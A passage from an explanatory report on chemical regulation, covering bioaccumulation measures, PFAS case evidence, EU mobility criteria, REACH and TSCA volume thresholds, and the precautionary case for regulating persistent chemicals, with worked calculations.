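Suppose that a lake contains 1 nanogram of a chemical per litre and the BCF is 5,000 litres per kilogram. Small fish then hold 5,000 nanograms per kilogram, or 5 micrograms. If larger fish eat the small ones and the concentration triples, they hold 15 micrograms per kilogram. If it triples again in the birds that eat the larger fish, the birds hold 45 micrograms per kilogram, which is 45,000 times the concentration in the water. *A Model-Based Prioritisation Exercise for the European Water Framework Directive* gives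 the general rule, in which the BAF is the BCF multiplied by the BMF at each step:

BAF = 5,000 × 3 × 3 = 45,000

The BCF measures only the first step. A chemical with a BCF of 1,500 is below both legal limits, but if its concentration also triples at each of the next two steps, it reaches 13,500 times the water concentration in the birds. A chemical with a BCF of 6,000 exceeds both limits, but if its concentration halves at each of those steps, it reaches only 1,500 times the water concentration.

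Scientists and regulators therefore disagree about which measure to use. According to *A critical review and weight of evidence approach for assessing the bioaccumulation of phenanthrene*, most jurisdictions set their limits as a BCF or BAF, while scientific guidance favours the BMF and TMF, with a threshold of 1. The BCF is easier to obtain because a laboratory can measure it in fish, by a standard OECD method, before the substance is sold. A TMF usually requires samples from wild animals already exposed to the substance.

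### PFOS and PFOA: build-up without fat

PFOS, which manufacturers used in fire-fighting foams and stain repellents, repels both water and fat, so laboratories cannot measure its log Kow. It attaches to proteins in the blood and liver. Sweden proposed adding PFOS to the Stockholm Convention in 2005, and the treaty's review committee adopted a risk profile for it in 2006. *ペルフルオロオクタンスルホン酸の危険性の概要* (2009), an outline of the hazards of PFOS from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, reproduces that profile.

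In the main laboratory test, on bluegill sunfish, PFOS had a BCF of 2,796, above the REACH limit of 2,000 but well below the treaty's 5,000. The fish took about 152 days in clean water to lose half of it. The livers of polar bears in the Canadian Arctic contained more PFOS than any other single organohalogen, a class of compounds that includes DDT and PCBs. The profile gives a BMF of more than 160 from seals to bears. The committee concluded that the BCF limit might not be a suitable measure for PFOS, and the member countries listed it in 2009.

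The BMF of 160 is uncertain because, as the committee warned, species differ in how strongly proteins in a given organ bind PFOS, so a comparison of organs may not reflect the whole body. The Government of Canada's *Ecological screening assessment report on perfluorooctane sulfonate, salts and precursors* has a similar problem, because it compares BCFs of 690 to 2,796 for whole fish in laboratories with BAFs of 6,300 to 125,000 for tissues of wild animals. Some of that gap comes from measuring organs rather than whole bodies, and some may come from related compounds that animals convert into PFOS. But the evidence that PFOS increases through food does not come from polar bear livers alone, since PFOS also had a TMF of 5.9 in a lake food web with trout at the top.

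PFOA has a much lower BCF. ECHA's *Member State Committee Support Document for Identification of Pentadecafluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (2013) puts it at 1.8 to 8.0, hundreds of times below the REACH limit. Estimates of log Kow were no help, because one computer program gave 2.69 and another gave 6.3, about a 4,000-fold difference in Kow. PFOA dissolves well in water, so fish can probably lose it quickly through their gills. In food webs of fish that eat other fish, its TMF was 0.3 to 0.58, meaning its concentration fell at each level. The concentration rose in food chains that end in air-breathing animals, with a TMF of 1.1 to 2.4 for wolves and 6.3 to 13 for dolphins.

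PFOA also has a long half-life in human blood, about 2 to 4 years. The build-up equation applies to a body as it does to a lake, so at a half-life of three years, someone who takes in a constant amount each day will eventually carry about 1,600 days' worth. The committee relied on data from mammals and people to judge that PFOA met the bioaccumulation criterion despite its low BCF.

### Chemicals that leave through gills but not through lungs

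Neutral compounds can also build up in mammals and birds without doing so in fish. Kelly, Ikonomou and colleagues (2007), in *Food Web–Specific Biomagnification of Persistent Organic Pollutants*, explained this by how the animals breathe. Fish lose a chemical to water through their gills, while air-breathing animals such as bears lose it to air through their lungs. The important quantity for a bear is therefore the octanol-air ratio, Koa, the chemical's concentration in octanol divided by its concentration in air.

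Suppose a compound has a log Kow of 4 and a log Koa of 8. At equilibrium with an animal's fat, a litre of air holds one ten-thousandth as much of the compound as a litre of water does. A fish can get rid of the compound through its gills, but a bear can hardly breathe it out. Unless the bear breaks it down or excretes it another way, each meal adds to the amount in its body.

Kelly and colleagues found that compounds with a log Kow between 2 and 5 and a high Koa did not biomagnify in aquatic food webs but could do so strongly in food webs with air-breathing animals. One example was hexachlorocyclohexane, the chemical in the insecticide lindane. Callaway (2007) reported in *Bears build up what fish flush out* that its concentration was the same in algae, shellfish and fish but high in polar bears. In the team's computer model of Inuit diets in northern Canada, some chemicals reached 2,000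 times their concentration at the base of the food chain.

The team estimated that a third of the organic chemicals in commercial use have this combination of a moderate Kow and a high Koa. Frank Gobas, who led the research, put the number in Canada at three to four thousand, according to Grist's *Chemical dangers to air-breathing animals overlooked, researchers say*. These chemicals are unconfirmed candidates for bioaccumulation. They build up only if animals cannot break them down, and Callaway notes that the study did not examine metabolism or health effects.

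Later fieldwork supports the mechanism. Fremlin and colleagues (2020) measured well-known POPs in a land food web and found that TMFs rose with both Koa and Kow. Compounds with a log Koa above 6 could biomagnify even if their log Kow was below 5. But POPs are known to resist breakdown, so this result does not show how many of the thousands of candidates would behave the same way.

### How regulators responded

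Gobas told Callaway in 2007 that governments were too busy with the existing criteria to want new ones. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707*, which added the new hazard classes to the EU's classification law, still defines bioaccumulative and very bioaccumulative substances by their BCF in aquatic species, but it also requires assessors to consider studies of land animals, measurements in human blood and milk, how quickly bodies eliminate the substance, and biomagnification.

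This broader evidence can determine whether a substance counts as bioaccumulative. In 2023 the EU identified PFHpA, a PFAS with one fewer carbon atom than PFOA, as a PBT and vPvB substance. ECHA cites half-lives of 74 days in pigs and up to 3.3 years in people, together with a BMF of 2.7 in pigs.

The approach works best for substances that have already spread. The case against PFOS and PFOA rested largely on evidence from polar bears, dolphins and human blood, which became available only after the compounds had been in use for decades. For a new substance, an assessor may have only a log Kow and a fish test. *The Dessau workshop on bioaccumulation* reports that the vast majority of research has covered aquatic organisms and uptake through gills, and that far less is known about air-breathing animals.

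Better models could provide earlier warnings. Models for neutral pollutants perform poorly for PFAS, so *A food web bioaccumulation model for the accumulation of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (Sun, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) added binding to blood proteins and elimination through the kidneys. Its predictions were closer to laboratory and field measurements for fish. However, the model could include those processes only because earlier research on PFAS had revealed them.

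### Mobility

Organic matter in soil and sediment retains many chemicals. Koc measures this as the concentration in organic carbon divided by the concentration in water. A substance with a low Koc stays in the water and moves with it.

A simple groundwater calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose an aquifer has 4 kilograms of sediment for every litre of water, and 0.1 per cent of the sediment is organic carbon. A dissolved substance then moves more slowly than the water by a factor of

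1 + 4 × 0.001 × Koc

If the water takes one year to reach a well, a substance with a log Koc of 2 takes 1.4 years, one with a log Koc of 3 takes 5 years, and one with a log Koc of 5 takes about 400 years. By then, even a fairly persistent substance will mostly have broken down.

Compounds that dissolve well in fat also tend to stick to organic matter, which makes them less mobile. A substance can still be both mobile and bioaccumulative if it accumulates by another mechanism. For example, the EU cited both PFHpA's mobility and its build-up in pigs and people.

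Mobile substances are a concern because they get into the water people drink. According to the Commission's regulation, sewage treatment removes many of them only partly, and some get through even the most advanced drinking-water plants. If releases continue, concentrations in the environment rise.

REACH had no criterion for mobility when the EU adopted it in 2006. A low log Kow even counted in a substance's favour, because it suggested a low BCF. The German Environment Agency's *Emergence of the PMT/vPvM criteria* describes how the agency developed one between 2009 and 2015, with the sources of drinking water in mind. The EU enacted a version only in 2023. Governments had built the original list of criteria around pollutants such as DDT and PCBs, which dissolve in fat and build up in fish. Persistence and bioaccumulation apply to any kind of harm, but regulators chose them, and how to measure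 them, based on the cases they knew. Screening against such a list can miss a substance that reaches millions of people by another route.

### The PMT and vPvM criteria

A persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT) substance must meet the same half-life limits as a PBT substance and have a log Koc below 3. It must also be toxic, which under the 2023 regulation can include disrupting hormones. A very persistent and very mobile (vPvM) substance must meet the stricter half-life limits and have a log Koc below 2, but it needs no evidence of toxicity. For substances that gain or lose an electric charge as acidity changes, assessors use the lowest log Koc between pH 4 and pH 9, the value at which the substance is most mobile.

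The classes have applied to new substances since 1 May 2025 and to new mixtures since 1 May 2026. Substances that were on the market before May 2025 had to be classified by 1 November 2026. Mixtures already on sale have until 1 May 2028, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025). The dates that the European Parliament and Council (2025) postponed in November 2025 belong to a separate amendment of the classification law.

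Classification requires a warning label but does not ban the substance. For a PMT substance, the label reads "Can cause long-lasting and diffuse contamination of water resources" (MSDS-Europe, *CLP 2026*). Companies normally classify their own substances, but the EU can also set a classification that binds every supplier. ECHA (2025) now includes the PMT and vPvM classes among its priorities for these binding classifications.

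### How many substances meet the criteria

Arp and Hale (2023) estimated how many substances fall into the new classes in *REACH: Guidance and Methods for the Identification and Assessment of PMT/vPvM Substances*, a report for the German Environment Agency. They started with the 22,400 substances that companies had registered under REACH by September 2019. They could identify an organic structure for 15,474 of these, and removing duplicates left 12,960 structures. Adding 445 known breakdown products brought the total to 13,405. The percentages are therefore shares of chemical structures rather than of registered substances, and they leave out almost 7,000 registrations for which the team found no organic structure.

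According to the report's summary, 1.9 per cent of the structures are PMT or vPvM and no conclusion is possible for 67 per cent, but these figures come from different sets of criteria. The 1.9 per cent is based on the mobility limits that the EU enacted. The 67 per cent is based on looser limits that the German agency proposed in 2019, with a log Koc below 4 for mobile substances and below 3 for very mobile ones.

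| Result | German proposal, all structures | EU criteria, all structures | EU criteria, over 10 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMT, vPvM or both | 343 (2.6%) | 259 (1.9%) | 139 (3.6%) |
| Persistent and mobile, toxicity not established | 421 (3.1%) | 347 (2.6%) | 175 (4.5%) |
| Neither PMT nor vPvM | 3,595 (27%) | 4,186 (31%) | 2,107 (54%) |
| Ambiguous data | 3,504 (26%) | 3,071 (23%) | 698 (18%) |
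| Too little data | 5,542 (41%) | 5,542 (41%) | 774 (20%) |
| Total | 13,405 | 13,405 | 3,893 |

Under the EU criteria, 64 per cent of cases had no conclusion because they were ambiguous or had too little data. Of the 259 structures that met the criteria, 98 qualified only as vPvM, without an established toxic effect. Another 347 were persistent and mobile but did not meet the vPvM limits and had no agreed finding of toxicity. If the law did not require toxicity for PMT substances, 606 structures would meet the criteria.

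Most of the structures remain unclassified, so it is premature to conclude, as Arp and Hale do from the low percentages, that the classes would have a very limited impact on the chemical market. The 259 are the cases that the available data could establish, and they make up 5.4 per cent of the structures outside the two undecided groups. The share among the undecided structures could be higher or lower, since companies and authorities do not choose at random which substances to study. Arp and Hale also calculate that about a third of the structures would be persistent and mobile if failing a cheap biodegradability test were enough to count as persistent.

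The main gap is in basic measurements. A log Koc was available for only about a fifth of registered substances, and Arp and Hale cite a 2013 UN count in which 220 of 95,000 industrial chemicals had a measured half-life. The gap is smaller where the law requires an assessment. REACH generally requires firms to check a substance for PBT and vPvB properties once they make or import 10 tonnes of it a year. The share of structures without a conclusion falls from 64 to 38 per cent when only those above that volume are counted.

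## Scale: production volume and release as a reason to look

Scale is how much of a substance companies make and how much of it enters the environment. Persistence and bioaccumulation depend largely on the structure of the molecule, but scale depends on how people use the substance. A compound that chemists use by the gram today may be a detergent ingredient in ten years, with the same half-life and bioconcentration factor.

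A government or a company can choose to reduce how much of a chemical is produced or released, but nobody can make an existing molecule less persistent. Scale can also grow after a regulator approves a substance on the basis of small sales, and the amount in the environment eventually grows in proportion. Rules based on scale deal with this by tying a company's duties to its current volume.

### Tonnage bands in REACH

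REACH requires a firm to register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of 1 tonne or more a year. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) sets out how the required data increase with tonnage.

| Tonnes a year, per firm | What the firm must supply |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Basic data (Annex VII); for some substances already on the market when REACH began, only physical and chemical properties |
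| 10 or more | Further data (Annex VIII) and a chemical safety assessment, which includes the check for PBT and vPvB properties |
| 100 or more | Proposals for the longer and costlier tests in Annex IX |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for the tests in Annex X as well |

The requirements are cumulative, so a firm whose output grows into a higher band must add that band's data. A firm can omit some tests if it shows that neither people nor the environment is exposed to the substance. Intermediates, which a factory consumes in making something else, need much less data if the firm keeps them under strict control.

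Tonnage also determined the order in which firms registered the substances already on the market. The deadline was 2010 for those above 1,000 tonnes, 2013 for those above 100 tonnes and 2018 for the rest. The 2010 deadline also applied to known carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxins from 1 tonne upwards, and to substances very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes. A lower-volume substance could therefore get an earlier deadline because of a known harm, but not because of persistence alone.

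The bands apply to each firm separately. If ten firms each make 9 tonnes of a substance, 90 tonnes reach the market and none of the ten has to carry out a chemical safety assessment.

In April 2026, the European Commission dropped a full revision of REACH that it had spent several years preparing. Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that reopening the law would not help when industry needed certainty (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The Commission could still raise the data requirements for the low tonnage bands by amending the annexes, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

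### Testing without a finding of hazard in the United States

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) two main grounds for requiring companies to test a chemical already on the market. The first is a finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. The second is based on scale and does not require a finding of risk. EPA must establish that companies make the chemical in substantial quantities, and either that substantial quantities enter the environment or that human exposure is significant or substantial. It must also find that existing data are insufficient to judge the chemical's effects and that testing is necessary.

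In 1990 a federal appeals court sent a test rule for the industrial chemical cumene back to EPA and told it to state its criteria for these exposure findings. EPA published the criteria in 1993, and its *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules* lists them. EPA had already adopted internal guidelines for new chemicals in 1988, and these appear in its *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA*.

| | Existing chemicals | New chemicals |
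|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 million pounds (about 454 tonnes) a year | 100 tonnes a year |
| Release | 1 million pounds, or 10% of production | Over 10 tonnes a year to the environment, or over 1 tonne a year to surface water after treatment |
| Workers | 1,000 | Over 1,000, or over 100 to 250 with specified levels of contact |
| Consumers | 10,000 | Presence in a consumer product where exposure is likely |
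| General population | 100,000 | Over 0.003 mg per kg of body weight a day through air, drinking water or groundwater |

A chemical has to meet the production threshold and at least one other threshold. For existing chemicals, EPA can also decide case by case that exposure is significant.

EPA told companies in its *1989 TSCA Industry Seminar Questions and Answers* that its exposure-based authority over new chemicals did not require it to consider toxicity. Companies submit few test results with a new chemical, so EPA often predicts its effects from its structure. Testing the high-exposure chemicals shows whether a prediction of low risk was right and how far EPA can trust such predictions in other cases.

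This route is slower for existing chemicals than the one based on suspected risk. EPA can issue an order to demand tests on a suspect chemical, but an exposure finding requires a formal rule, with public notice and comment. The exposure finding also only lets EPA collect data, so it still needs evidence about risk before it can restrict the chemical. EPA has more power over new chemicals, because it can impose controls while it waits for the results.

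### Waiving tests when exposure is low

Low volume can also exempt a company from duties. *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, lets a firm that plans to make no more than 10 tonnes a year of a new chemical send EPA a short notice 30 days in advance instead of the full one. EPA raised the limit from 1 tonne to 10 in 1995. If a second firm applies to make the same chemical, EPA must consider the combined volume, which avoids the gap in the REACH bands. PFAS no longer qualify, and neither do PBT chemicals if EPA expects releases and potentially unreasonable exposure. A non-PFAS chemical that is very persistent but has no known toxicity may still qualify, because the rule does not count it as a PBT chemical, unless EPA finds that it may cause serious effects.

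An exposure trigger prompts a closer look when exposure is high, whereas the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) is an intake so low that an assessor can do without toxicity tests on the substance. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) allows assessors to use the TTC when they know the chemical's structure, have few toxicity data and can estimate exposure, but not where EU food law requires toxicity data anyway.

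The threshold comes from chemicals that laboratories have already tested. Researchers find the highest dose of each chemical that had no effect, take the 5th percentile of these doses, so that 95 per cent are higher, and divide it by a safety factor. If the 5th percentile is 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and the safety factor is 100, the threshold is 1.5 micrograms per kilogram a day, or 90 micrograms a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms. An assessor can then set aside an untested substance if people take in only 10 micrograms of it a day. According to *Development of Screening Tools for the Interpretation of Chemical Biomonitoring Data*, the earliest versions used data on carcinogens, on the assumption that a dose low enough to protect against cancer would protect against every other effect. Later versions added data on other effects and took chemical structure into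 account.

This rests on the statistical assumption that the untested substance resembles the tested ones. *Focusing Points on FSCJ's Guideline Recently Established*, on Japan's rules for food packaging, says the assumption is unsafe for substances of a kind missing from the data, such as metals, and for effects that may occur below the 5th percentile, such as nerve damage and toxicity from bioaccumulation. The European Food Safety Authority and the World Health Organization also exclude substances that they expect to bioaccumulate in people, according to *Practical application of the interim internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)*, which gives the example of dioxins, whose half-lives in the body are several years.

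Low exposures to different chemicals can also add up to an unsafe total, even when each is within its own limit. A group of chemists has therefore proposed stricter limits for single substances in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026). In the US, EPA began using exposure thresholds in its assessments of new chemicals in the mid-1990s, to focus its limited resources on the largest exposures. It dropped them in August 2022 and now reviews all exposures (EPA, 2022). The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, opposed the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) itself when EPA proposed using it in ranking existing chemicals, and called the agency's reliance on it "misplaced" (EDF, 2018).

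### Equal stocks, unequal recovery

Bioaccumulation defeats a rule based on daily intake because a small inflow can build up to a large stock. Persistence does the same to a rule based on annual tonnage. Take two chemicals that escape entirely into the environment. Companies release 10,000 tonnes a year of one, which has a half-life of 2 days, and 10 tonnes a year of the other, which has a half-life of 2,000 days. The build-up equation gives both the same steady-state stock:

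(10,000 / 365) × 2 / ln 2 = (10 / 365) × 2,000 / ln 2 ≈ 79 tonnes

| | Short-lived chemical | Long-lived chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10,000 tonnes a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Half-life | 2 days | 2,000 days |
| Stock after one year | 79 tonnes | 9.4 tonnes |
| Stock at steady state | 79 tonnes | 79 tonnes |
| Time to fall to 1% after a ban | 13 days | 36 years |
| Sum of each day's stock after a ban | 228 tonne-days | 228,000 tonne-days |

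A stock falls to 1 per cent after about 6.6 half-lives, which is 13 days for the short-lived chemical and 36 years for the long-lived one. The last row is the sum of the stock on every day after the ban, a rough measure of future exposure. It is 1,000 times larger for the long-lived chemical, even though the two stocks were equal on the day of the ban.

Scale and persistence can therefore substitute for each other in estimating how much of a substance is in the environment, but not in estimating how quickly a mistake can be corrected.

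Tonnage rules treat the two chemicals differently. At 10,000 tonnes a year, the short-lived chemical is subject to every REACH annex. The long-lived one only just reaches the band in which the firm must check for PBT and vPvB properties, and its volume is low enough for the US exemption for new chemicals. At 9 tonnes a year it would not need the EU check either, but with a half-life of ten years it would eventually build up to 130 tonnes.

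### Persistent substances at low volume

Brooke and Burns (2010), in *Environmental prioritisation of low production volume substances under REACH*, looked for real cases for the Environment Agency in England and Wales. EU officials had already reviewed substances sold at more than 1,000 tonnes a year for PBT and vPvB properties. Brooke and Burns started with 7,829 substances that individual companies had supplied at 10 to 1,000 tonnes a year in the early 1990s, and cut these to 666 by comparing them with existing hazard lists. They then used software to estimate each substance's breakdown and log Kow from its structure, and added some candidates from earlier studies of particular industries. They ended up with 184 candidates and rated 103 of them high priority because they seemed to meet the screening criteria and have widespread uses.

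None of the 184 candidates was a confirmed PBT or vPvB substance, and the count of 103 high-priority candidates may be too high, because a candidate counted as high priority unless the team found no supplier, evidence that it was only an intermediate, or measurements that contradicted the software's predictions. At least one of the 103 did prove serious. In 2023 the parties to the Stockholm Convention listed UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight.

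The search will also have missed some substances. Most of the hazard lists covered chemicals with known or predicted toxicity. Brooke and Burns left out those whose only classification was for possible long-term effects in water, although they recognised that some could be vPvB. They also left out breakdown products and everything below 10 tonnes a year. The study was therefore weakest at finding very persistent substances with no known harm, which hazard-agnostic screening is meant to catch.

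The tonnage bands make such substances hard to find. Brooke and Burns noted that measured half-lives and BCFs rarely exist for low-volume substances. Under REACH, a firm normally has to supply bioconcentration data only at 100 tonnes a year or more. Below that, ECHA expects little more than a ready biodegradability test, a log Kow and some aquatic toxicity data.

### Tonnage and release

Tonnage is also a poor guide to how much of a substance is released. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 tonnes a year of an intermediate in closed equipment and loses 0.01 per cent of it, or 0.1 tonnes. If households use 20 tonnes a year of a fragrance and wash 90 per cent of it down the drain, they release 18 tonnes, 180 times as much as the factory.

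The American thresholds deal with this by requiring evidence of release or exposure as well as production, and REACH does so by relaxing its requirements for intermediates and for substances without exposure. But these corrections need information that regulators often lack. Brooke and Burns had to rely largely on confidential company submissions, about ten years old, for information on how their 184 candidates were used. A practical advantage of tonnage is that a firm knows it before anyone has run a test. The same advantage accounts for much of the appeal of compute thresholds in AI rules.

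### Scores that let one property cancel another

A regulator that has several of these measurements has to combine them. In 2011 the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, proposed a tool that would rank chemicals for EPA by adding up points. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, reviewed it in *ACC's chemical prioritization tool* (2011). Each chemical received 1 to 4 points for hazard and 1 to 5 for exposure. The exposure score combined production volume, type of use, and persistence and bioaccumulation, so a low volume could offset a long half-life. Denison also objected that, because the exposure scale was longer, low exposure could lower a chemical's rank more easily than high hazard could raise it.

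Adding points can be a valid way to compare steady-state stocks. A chemical's stock is proportional to its emissions multiplied by its half-life, so the logarithm of the stock is the sum of their logarithms plus a constant. If a scheme gives one point for each tenfold increase in volume above 1 tonne a year and in half-life above 1 day, the short-lived chemical in the example above gets 4 points for volume and 0.3 for half-life, and the long-lived one gets 1 and 3.3. Both correctly total 4.3, because their stocks are equal. But a regulator who sees only the total cannot tell that recovery takes 13 days for the first chemical and 36 years for the second.

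The industry's tool was cruder than this, because it had a single cut-off for persistence. A half-life under 180 days counted as not persistent, and one of 2,000 days counted the same as one of 200. Denison's *Expansion of my critique of the ACC tool’s persistence and bioaccumulation criteria* compares this with EPA's policy for new chemicals, which sets the first limit at 60 days in water. The tool's limit for bioaccumulation, a factor of 5,000, was the one the Stockholm Convention uses to select candidates for a worldwide ban, although the tool was only meant to decide which chemicals deserved a closer look. The highest score for volume began at 100 million pounds a year (about 45,000 tonnes), 100 times the level at which EPA calls a chemical high-volume, so even the 10,000-tonne chemical would not have received it.

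The tool gave top priority for persistence and bioaccumulation only to chemicals with both properties, and it relied on measurements available for almost every chemical. Denison pointed out that it would have missed PFOA, because PFOA builds up in blood and the tool considered only build-up in fat. It would also have given little weight to bisphenol A, which is neither persistent nor bioaccumulative. Yet more than 90 per cent of Americans had bisphenol A in their bodies, because they took it in as fast as they eliminated it.

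Denison and the trade association were on opposite sides of a political fight over chemical law, but anyone can check these objections because they concern the arithmetic and the cut-offs. Denison also praised parts of the tool, including its use of production volume and its rule that missing hazard data should raise a chemical's priority. The trade association had cited Canada's review of its existing chemicals in support of the tool, but Denison pointed out that Canada used separate criteria for hazard and exposure and passed a chemical to the next stage if it met either. Separate criteria keep a low score on one property from hiding a high score on another. They also send more chemicals forward, and Denison thought EPA lacked the resources in 2011 to run even the industry's scheme.

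## The argument for acting before a harm is known

Most chemical rules use persistence, bioaccumulation or volume only to decide which substances deserve a closer look. Some scientists go further. They argue that an amplifier, a property that makes any harm larger, wider or longer-lasting, can justify restricting a chemical by itself. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a chemical.
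2. Scientists can measure amplifiers such as persistence early, before they know of any harm.
3. Higher and longer exposure makes it more likely that some unknown effect will occur.
4. A late discovery costs more if nobody can reverse the exposure.
5. Therefore, a strong enough amplifier is sufficient reason to act.

Evidence can support or weaken the argument's premises, but the conclusion also requires a judgement about how much people should give up now to avoid a harm that may not exist.

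### From Stephenson to planetary boundaries

Klöpffer's 1989 German review, *Persistenz und Abbaubarkeit in der Beurteilung des Umweltverhaltens anthropogener Chemikalien*, credits M. E. Stephenson with the first completely clear statement of persistence as a criterion, in 1977. Stephenson argued for concern about persistent materials even when they cause no detectable damage and there seems little reason to worry. A persistent material accumulates for as long as people release it, and an effect that is unimportant at low levels may become important at high ones. By then it could be "extremely difficult if not impossible to do anything about it". By applying the criterion strictly, Stephenson identified major pollutants that other scoring methods missed because the pollutants' toxicity figures were not alarming.

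Klöpffer explains why more toxicity testing would not solve the problem. In a factory, toxicologists have to protect one species, adult humans, for about eight hours a day, and they can extrapolate with some confidence from tests on other mammals. Outside the factory, they would have to protect countless species, the ways they depend on one another, and the air, water and soil. Tests on single species cannot show how pollutants act together, or whether a chemical disrupts the signals organisms use to communicate. Even an ideal set of tests would reflect only what scientists knew at the time.

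Cousins and colleagues give the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used as refrigerants and in aerosols. In 1973 James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, an effect that no test on animals would have found.

Klöpffer describes the use of any chemical as a large field experiment, an idea from a 1982 paper by Frische and colleagues. If the results are bad, people can end the experiment only if the chemical breaks down, and faster breakdown ends it sooner. Klöpffer concludes that nobody should release persistent substances into the environment unless there is no other solution.

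In 1994, Martin Scheringer and M. Berg proposed a way to measure this kind of threat. *Measures of Endangerment* (Müller-Herold, 1996) illustrates their idea with a mining company choosing between two equally powerful explosives, one conventional and one nuclear. The products of the conventional explosive disappear within weeks and travel perhaps a few dozen kilometres. The nuclear explosive leaves fission products that last for hundreds or thousands of years, long enough to spread around the world. After a single blast the difference may not matter much, because the fission products become dilute. But if companies will repeat such blasts many times in many places, they could reasonably choose between the explosives based only on how long their products last and how far they spread, without first calculating the health effects.

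Scheringer and Berg's two measures are temporal range, which is the half-life in the environment as a whole, and spatial range, which is how far a chemical travels before it breaks down. Scheringer, Hungerbühler and Matthies (2001), in *The Spatial Scale of Organic Chemicals in Multimedia Fate Modeling*, define spatial range as the distance that contains 95 per cent of the contamination. For a chemical that spreads through the mixing of the air,

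spatial range ≈ 3 × √(D × τ)

where D is the rate of mixing and τ is the average time the chemical stays in the air. A chemical that stays four times as long spreads twice as far. Beyond about 130 days the formula no longer works, because the chemical is spreading around the whole planet.

Another measure, the characteristic travel distance, is the distance at which the concentration of a chemical carried by a steady wind has fallen to 37 per cent of its initial value. It equals the wind speed multiplied by τ. With a wind of 4 metres a second and a half-life in air of 2 days, the limit in the Stockholm Convention, the distance is about 1,000 kilometres if breakdown is the only loss.

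A chemist can calculate these figures without toxicity data, while a new chemical is still being designed. The 2001 paper also gives a moral reason for using them, which is that people far away or not yet born should not be exposed to a chemical from which they get no benefit.

Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, applied similar reasoning to the planet as a whole. In 2009 a group of scientists had proposed a set of "planetary boundaries", limits within which humanity can operate safely. They included chemical pollution but did not define a limit for it. Persson and colleagues replied that there is no single boundary for chemicals. In their view, a chemical poses a threat of this kind if three conditions hold at the same time:

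- It has an unknown disruptive effect on a vital Earth system process.
- Nobody discovers the effect until it is a global problem.
- The effect is not readily reversible.

CFCs had a harmful effect that nobody knew about, they spread worldwide before anyone noticed it, and the damage was hard to reverse. Persistence and long-range transport help to predict whether a chemical could spread in this way and whether its damage would be hard to reverse. It is much harder to predict whether a chemical has an unknown effect. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, found this the most difficult condition to use in setting priorities. They recommended ranking chemicals mainly by exposure, while monitoring the Earth's natural cycles for signs of disruption. Ranking by exposure identifies chemicals that could become a global problem but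 doesn't predict which ones will.

### The P-sufficient approach and essential use

In 2019, Cousins and colleagues used this argument to propose a "P-sufficient approach", under which high persistence alone would be enough to regulate a chemical. Persistence would serve as a proxy for harmful effects, because scientists can never list them all. As a rough guide, they call a chemical highly persistent if its half-life exceeds six months in at least one medium, but they leave the legal limit for others to set. The approach would cover only a small share of organic chemicals and leave existing rules in place for the rest.

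In the EU, regulators could use the existing limits for "very persistent" substances and evidence they already accept, such as simulation tests, field studies and comparisons with similar chemicals. A company whose chemical exceeded the limits would have to estimate and minimise emissions of that chemical, as it already must for PBT and vPvB substances. The EU could also list the chemical as a substance of very high concern.

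The proposal drops bioaccumulation as a criterion, as well as toxicity. Cousins and colleagues reason that a highly persistent chemical often stays in the environment much longer than in any animal's body. After a ban, the level in animals can therefore fall only as fast as the level around them, whatever the bioconcentration factor.

When Cousins and colleagues made the proposal, they knew of no jurisdiction that regulated chemicals for high persistence alone. The EU's vPvM class, added in 2023, comes closer because it requires only high persistence and high mobility. But a very persistent substance with a log Koc of 3 and a BCF of 1,000 binds too strongly to soil to count as very mobile and builds up too little in fish to count as very bioaccumulative. Unless other evidence shows that it accumulates, it is neither vPvM nor vPvB.

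A finding of high persistence would not ban every use of a chemical. Regulators would first divide its uses into two groups:

- A use is essential if it is indispensable for health or safety and has no technically and economically feasible alternative.
- A use is non-essential if alternatives exist, or if the substance has no essential function in the product and only convenience or market opportunity drives the use.

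Non-essential uses would end first. Essential uses could continue, but companies would have to work on alternatives and prevent emissions, for example by collecting and recycling the product. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, in *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution*, give medical devices as a possible essential use of PFAS and cosmetics as a non-essential one.

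The two definitions do not cover every case. A computer chip for an office machine is more than a convenience and may have no feasible alternative, but it is not indispensable for anyone's health or safety. Dosunmu and colleagues report that the Stockholm Convention's review committee has recommended a time-limited exemption for semiconductors in its proposal to list another group of PFAS. Regulators still have to weigh the benefits in such cases.

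### How exposure changes the odds

Higher exposure can make an unknown effect more likely, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a chemical becomes harmful at some unknown concentration between 1 nanogram and 1 milligram per litre. This range covers six powers of ten, and we assume the harmful level is equally likely to lie in any of them. If a river contains 10 nanograms per litre, one of the six lies below its concentration, so the chance that the river exceeds the harmful level is 1 in 6.

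Now suppose the concentration rises 600-fold, to 6,000 nanograms per litre. This is about how much the total stock grew in the model by Cousins and colleagues when the half-life rose from 2 days to 2,000. The chance becomes

log₁₀(6,000) / 6 = 3.78 / 6 ≈ 63 per cent

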